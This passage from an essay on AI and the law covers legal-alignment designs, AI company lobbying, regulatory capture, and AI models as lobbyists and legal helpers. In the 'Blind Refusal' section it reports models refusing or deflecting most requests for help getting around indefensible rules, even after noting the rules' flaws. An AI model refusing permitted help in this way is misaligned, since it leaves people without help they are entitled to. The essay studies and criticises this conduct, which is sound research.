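Somebody also has to tell AI systems what the law is. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and an AI system that had to accept them would offer little protection against the president. If the system followed court rulings instead, one district judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about what the law requires to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

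### Refusing without judging the rule

Today's models may already be too reluctant to help people break bad rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) use the title phrase to mean refusing to help someone break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair, for comparison. Others came from a body with no right to make them, had indefensible content or worked unfairly in practice. In the remaining cases, the user had a good reason for an exception. The rule-makers included governments, employers, landlords and lenders. An automated check rejected cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. In one case that passed, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

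The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families: five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and two each of Anthropic's Claude 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4, Zhipu's GLM 5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Several of these families have newer versions, which may behave differently. GPT-5.4 then classified the responses, with no indication of which model had written each one. Two people checked 200 of its classifications and nearly always agreed about whether a response had helped.

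The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of cases where the rule was indefensible (14,650 of 19,430 responses). The quality of the rule made some difference, since they helped in 24.6 per cent of those cases and in 4.2 per cent of cases where the rule was fair. More than half of the requests called for knowledge that others could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. When Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the time.

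In 57.5 per cent of the responses about indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. The true share is probably lower, because the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 overcounted these responses. Even so, the models often discussed what might be wrong with a rule but still declined to help.

The 75.4 per cent figure includes *deflections*, in which the model offered sympathy, general information or legal alternatives but not the help the user wanted. Pattison and colleagues designed the requests so that users wanted to evade the rule, not to complain about it or find a lawyer. A model that tells a tenant how to challenge an unfair rule may be helping her, but Pattison and colleagues count that as declining. Many of the rules weren't laws, so the study measures a general reluctance to help people break rules and doesn't test any of the legal alignment proposals.

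Making models more permissive wouldn't solve the problem. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with only 8 to 11 per cent of requests to get round indefensible rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of them, but also helped people get round a third of the fair rules. Claude and Gemini discussed the legitimacy of rules more consistently than the others, but no model was willing to help people get round most indefensible rules while refusing to help them get round fair ones.

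### Ten thousand lawful lawsuits

Suppose a lender has 10,000 overdue loans. It expects a lawsuit to bring in $600 from each of 2,000 borrowers with steady jobs and $100 from each of the other 8,000. Each lawsuit costs $300, so the lender sues only the 2,000. It then gets an AI assistant that prepares and files the papers, which cuts the cost to $50 a case, so it sues everybody. The lender makes an extra $400,000 from the other 8,000 borrowers and saves money on the lawsuits it would have filed anyway. Every lawsuit is lawful. Most borrowers will probably lose without a hearing, since the Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that courts decided more than 70 per cent of such cases by default, usually because the borrower didn't respond.

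One of the 8,000 asks the same assistant for help. Her contract requires her to keep her wages in the account the lender collects payments from, but she wants to move this week's wages to another bank so she can buy insulin first. The assistant replies that it can't help her break an agreement. Although it has broken no rule and has held both sides to the same standard, the lender can now enforce thousands of claims it used to give up, and the borrower can't get help departing from one term for a week.

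The main designs would handle the two requests differently.

| Design | The lender's lawsuits | The borrower's request | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance | Files them all | Probably refuses | Enforces every rule, however it became law |
| Law as a minimum, with the developer's ethics on top | May decline some | Refuses if it counts the breach as unlawful | The developer's values return |
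| A core set of laws | Files them all | Can help, because contract terms are outside the core | Somebody has to choose the core |
| Human rights override other law | Files them if borrowers can get a fair hearing | May help, to protect her health | Rights are broad, and often conflict |
| The model decides which laws count | May refuse | May help | Nobody can predict its choices or vote on them |

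Kolt and colleagues favour treating law as a minimum, to which developers can add other standards. An assistant could then refuse some lawful but cruel requests. But it still couldn't help someone who has a good reason to break a bad law, because extra standards can only add to what the law forbids. Even full compliance with the law leaves the borrower's case uncertain. Holmes thought a duty to keep a contract meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay damages, and on that view the borrower isn't asking to do anything illegal.

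A human-rights override works best in extreme cases. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. The override is less useful for ordinary debts, because the Universal Declaration protects both property and an adequate standard of living, so lender and borrower can each appeal to it. Most Africans also had no say in the Declaration's adoption.

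Letting the model decide which laws count would give it the most freedom to help the borrower. Kolt and colleagues warn that this could make the law more uncertain, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. People already decide for themselves which laws to ignore, but they do so separately and have to answer for it. When an English jury spared one thief, the next jury could still convict another. A popular model would make much the same choice for millions of users, and its developer could change that choice overnight.

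The rules for lawyers suggest a better approach for assistants that advise private citizens. An American lawyer may explain to a client the consequences of any course of action, legal or not, but may not help the client commit a crime or fraud. An assistant that followed this rule could tell the borrower what the lender might do if she moved her wages, and let her decide. People could still resist a law, and the assistant would not have to choose which laws deserved resistance.

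The same professional rules forbid lawyers from bringing frivolous claims, so the assistant would also have to check that each of the 10,000 debts was genuine before it sued. If they were all genuine, it would still file every lawsuit. To stop that, borrowers would need a change in the law, such as a higher filing fee for lenders that sue in bulk, and the lender would have good reason to lobby against it.

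## What changes when the firms that build AI also help write the law?

An AI company can lobby for laws that suit its business, just as a lender can lobby against a filing fee. But the AI company can also train its models to obey the laws it helped write, then cite their obedience as proof that the company behaves well. Lauren Edelman found something similar in workplaces, where judges came to accept employers' own complaint procedures as a sign of fair treatment.

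When AI companies help write the law, a safety audit can mislead customers even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose 100 companies sell AI systems, half of them careful and half careless, and every careful company passes the audit that the law requires. If the audit catches 30 of the careless companies, 70 companies pass, and 71 per cent of those are careful. If lobbying weakens the audit so that it catches only five, 95 pass, and 53 per cent of those are careful. A customer who knew nothing about a company would put the chance that it is careful at 50 per cent, so learning that it passed the weakened audit barely changes that estimate.

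### Choosing which law to obey

An AI developer can also change what its models treat as lawful without changing any statute, because for now it decides whether they follow the law of the user's country, the server's country or its own. Banking shows how valuable the choice of law can be. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge out-of-state customers any interest rate its home state allowed. In 1980 South Dakota, which had just removed its limit on interest rates, passed a bill Citibank had helped draft that let the bank move its credit card business there. Citibank could then charge New Yorkers more than New York's limit, and an AI system checking those rates would have found them legal.

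Veitch (2025) similarly argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that much of what technology companies do to avoid accountability is already lawful, and that they can switch jurisdictions when a government tries to hold them to account. This is convincing, but Veitch's larger claim, that autonomous AI is escaping the distinction between legal and illegal altogether, is more doubtful, because a court can still hold the company that runs a system liable for what the system does.

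### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

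These totals cover many subjects besides AI safety. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's second-quarter disclosures listed copyright, cloud computing and privacy. Industries that fear AI also lobby. Bloomberg Government found that the recording industry's trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, which rivalled Nvidia's spending.

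The amount of campaign money is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and their investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that some of these super PACs, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who proposed them.

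Anthropic paid for opposition to the best known of them, Leading the Future. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions this in a December 2026 post, reproduced in full in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). So the $180 million wasn't all on one side, and the AI safety campaigner whom POGO quotes is wrong to say that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The $180 million total is still small compared with what the companies have at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so it comes to about a cent for every $100 of their combined value. A similar ratio of political donations to defence contracts puzzled Ansolabehere and his colleagues. It is too early to know what the money bought, because the Congress it helped to elect doesn't sit until January.

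### What companies got into the drafts

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophes. Amodei recalls writing several alternative structures for the bill and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He thought the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and none was. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

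A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. According to Amodei, Anthropic had written a stronger draft that became one of the bill's sources, but the bill's author had to compromise until one large company besides Anthropic would at least stay neutral. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects if they report dangers.

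Amodei defends the outcome and Winshell criticises it, but they agree that companies' objections weakened the bill. If a bill can't pass while every large company opposes it, it can be only about as strict as the least hostile company will accept. A company can also push for stricter laws. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing Illinois' frontier AI law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

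AI companies had mixed success in influencing the EU's AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk, and under the final act they don't. In 2023 the French company Mistral, which a former French digital minister advised, pressed for lighter rules, and France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The EU imposed binding duties on these developers anyway, with heavier ones for the models that take the most computing power to train.

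### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to some members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. AI companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

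Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could look for the least demanding one. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim does credit it with good rules on company security and on models that escape control.

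*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the law should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and promised to revise the language on state laws. He also pointed out that the risk threshold came directly from California law. Anthropic had supplied a draft for California's SB 53, so this is a small example of a firm helping to write a law and then citing it as an existing standard. But neither Cimino nor Amodei says that the threshold came from Anthropic.

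Amodei later admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and shouldn't have looked like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices. He still defended the use of courts, arguing that agencies with wide discretion often become lax and that having to justify themselves to a judge often makes them stricter. He may be right, but this is a better argument for letting courts review the agency than for telling courts to weigh only the downsides of acting.

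### Two accusations of capture

The following month, Amodei (2026) proposed tougher measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for laws covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and control over how quickly the most advanced models appear. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A law would prevent companies from dropping these steps when they become expensive, which they can do while the steps are voluntary.

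According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed an earlier version of the plan in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to the November proposals.

In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes his alternative to new safety rules, which is to let people sue companies whose products harm them rather than have officials approve models. One version of the capture argument is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors, as costly drug trials do. Suppose audits cost every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with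 $20 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $100 million.

But Anthropic's draft included a $500 million revenue test, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). If this works like a similar test in SB 53, which reserves the heaviest duties for companies above that level, the smaller company would avoid most of the cost. A challenger that had just crossed the threshold would bear the heaviest burden, spending 4 per cent of its revenue on audits.

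A slowdown might also protect the company that is ahead, which Karpf points out is currently Anthropic. But a limit on using the strongest models to build their successors would apply to the leader first and might let others catch up. Which effect is larger depends on how long the slowdown lasts and which companies it covers.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" because he thinks the rules originated with big business. George Stigler would not have seen that as a reason to reject the word, since he thought many agencies had served their industries from the start.

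Other critics think the industry has captured policy by preventing regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, says the lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support. Amodei says he read public choice economics in 2024 to see whether the capture charge was fair, and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation mostly makes no sense. He was thinking of the charge that safety rules are a form of capture. His own account of SB 53 is some of the best evidence that the industry has captured policy by preventing regulation.

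The table applies Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof to three possible cases of capture.

| Case | What did the public interest require? | Did policy move towards the industry? | Did the industry cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Disputed | Yes, it lost liability and whistleblower provisions | Probably, by Amodei's and Winshell's accounts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Disputed | Not yet, since it isn't law | Anthropic wrote it |
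| No federal frontier AI law | Disputed | Policy stayed where many companies wanted it | Unclear, since Trump also opposed regulation |

SB 53 comes closest to meeting the standard. A stronger case would need a record of who asked for each amendment and evidence of what would have passed without them. Amodei knows a lot about the negotiations, but he is defending his own company's strategy.

The first column is the hardest to fill in because people disagree about how dangerous the models are. If a model could kill thousands of people, the public lost a lot when the liability provisions were removed, but if that danger is remote, the public may have gained from cheaper products.

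### AI systems as lobbyists

John Nay, who recommended law as a source of values for AI, also tested whether a language model could do a lobbyist's work. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), he gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, then asked whether each bill mattered to the company. The model was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9 per cent, and the previous model was right in 52.2 per cent.

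The model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill that would require the government to negotiate drug prices and might have cost the company money. Nay then prompted the model to seek changes that would raise profits and to give broader reasons for them. Its next letter included a request that officials consider research and marketing costs so that prices would be "fair and reasonable".

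Current models could do the job far better than that one. Legislators had trouble spotting machine-written letters even before Nay's test. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by an early language model. The response rate for the model's emails was lower by less than 2 percentage points.

Public comments on regulations are also easy to fake. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them. Officials could identify many of those because they repeated the same text, but a language model can word each comment differently.

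Nay worried that AI lobbying would make law unreliable as evidence of what people value. If one model helps write a statute and a later model learns values from that statute, the later model is partly learning from the earlier one.

Nay also thought cheap lobbying might help charities and ordinary citizens more than rich companies. A tenants' group with an AI assistant could read every draft housing regulation and object to the bad ones, including many that businesses now get through unopposed. But he conceded that campaign donations are arguably more influential than letters, and an official who receives a million competent comments may listen to the people he already knows.

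### Cheap lawyers for both sides

AI could make a bigger difference in court, where many people have no help. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. An AI assistant that explains a summons and drafts a reply could save many of them from losing by default. But it can also invent a precedent, and someone without a lawyer is unlikely to notice.

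Companies also get cheaper legal help from AI. Suppose a debt collector files 10,000 lawsuits a year, and 2,000 of the people it sues have a good defence, such as having already paid. If only 5 per cent of those 2,000 respond, and everyone who responds wins, 1,900 people lose cases they should have won. If free AI help raises the response rate to 50 per cent, only 1,000 do. But if AI also lets the collector file 20,000 lawsuits, and the same share of people have a good defence, 2,000 people lose cases they should have won. That is 100 more than before AI, even though each person with a good defence is ten times as likely to win.

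Like other repeat players, the debt collector also learns from its 20,000 cases which arguments work. An AI assistant could give borrowers the same advantage if its developer pooled the records of thousands of their cases. The developer would need the borrowers' permission to use those records, and a reason to help borrowers when debt collectors might pay it more.
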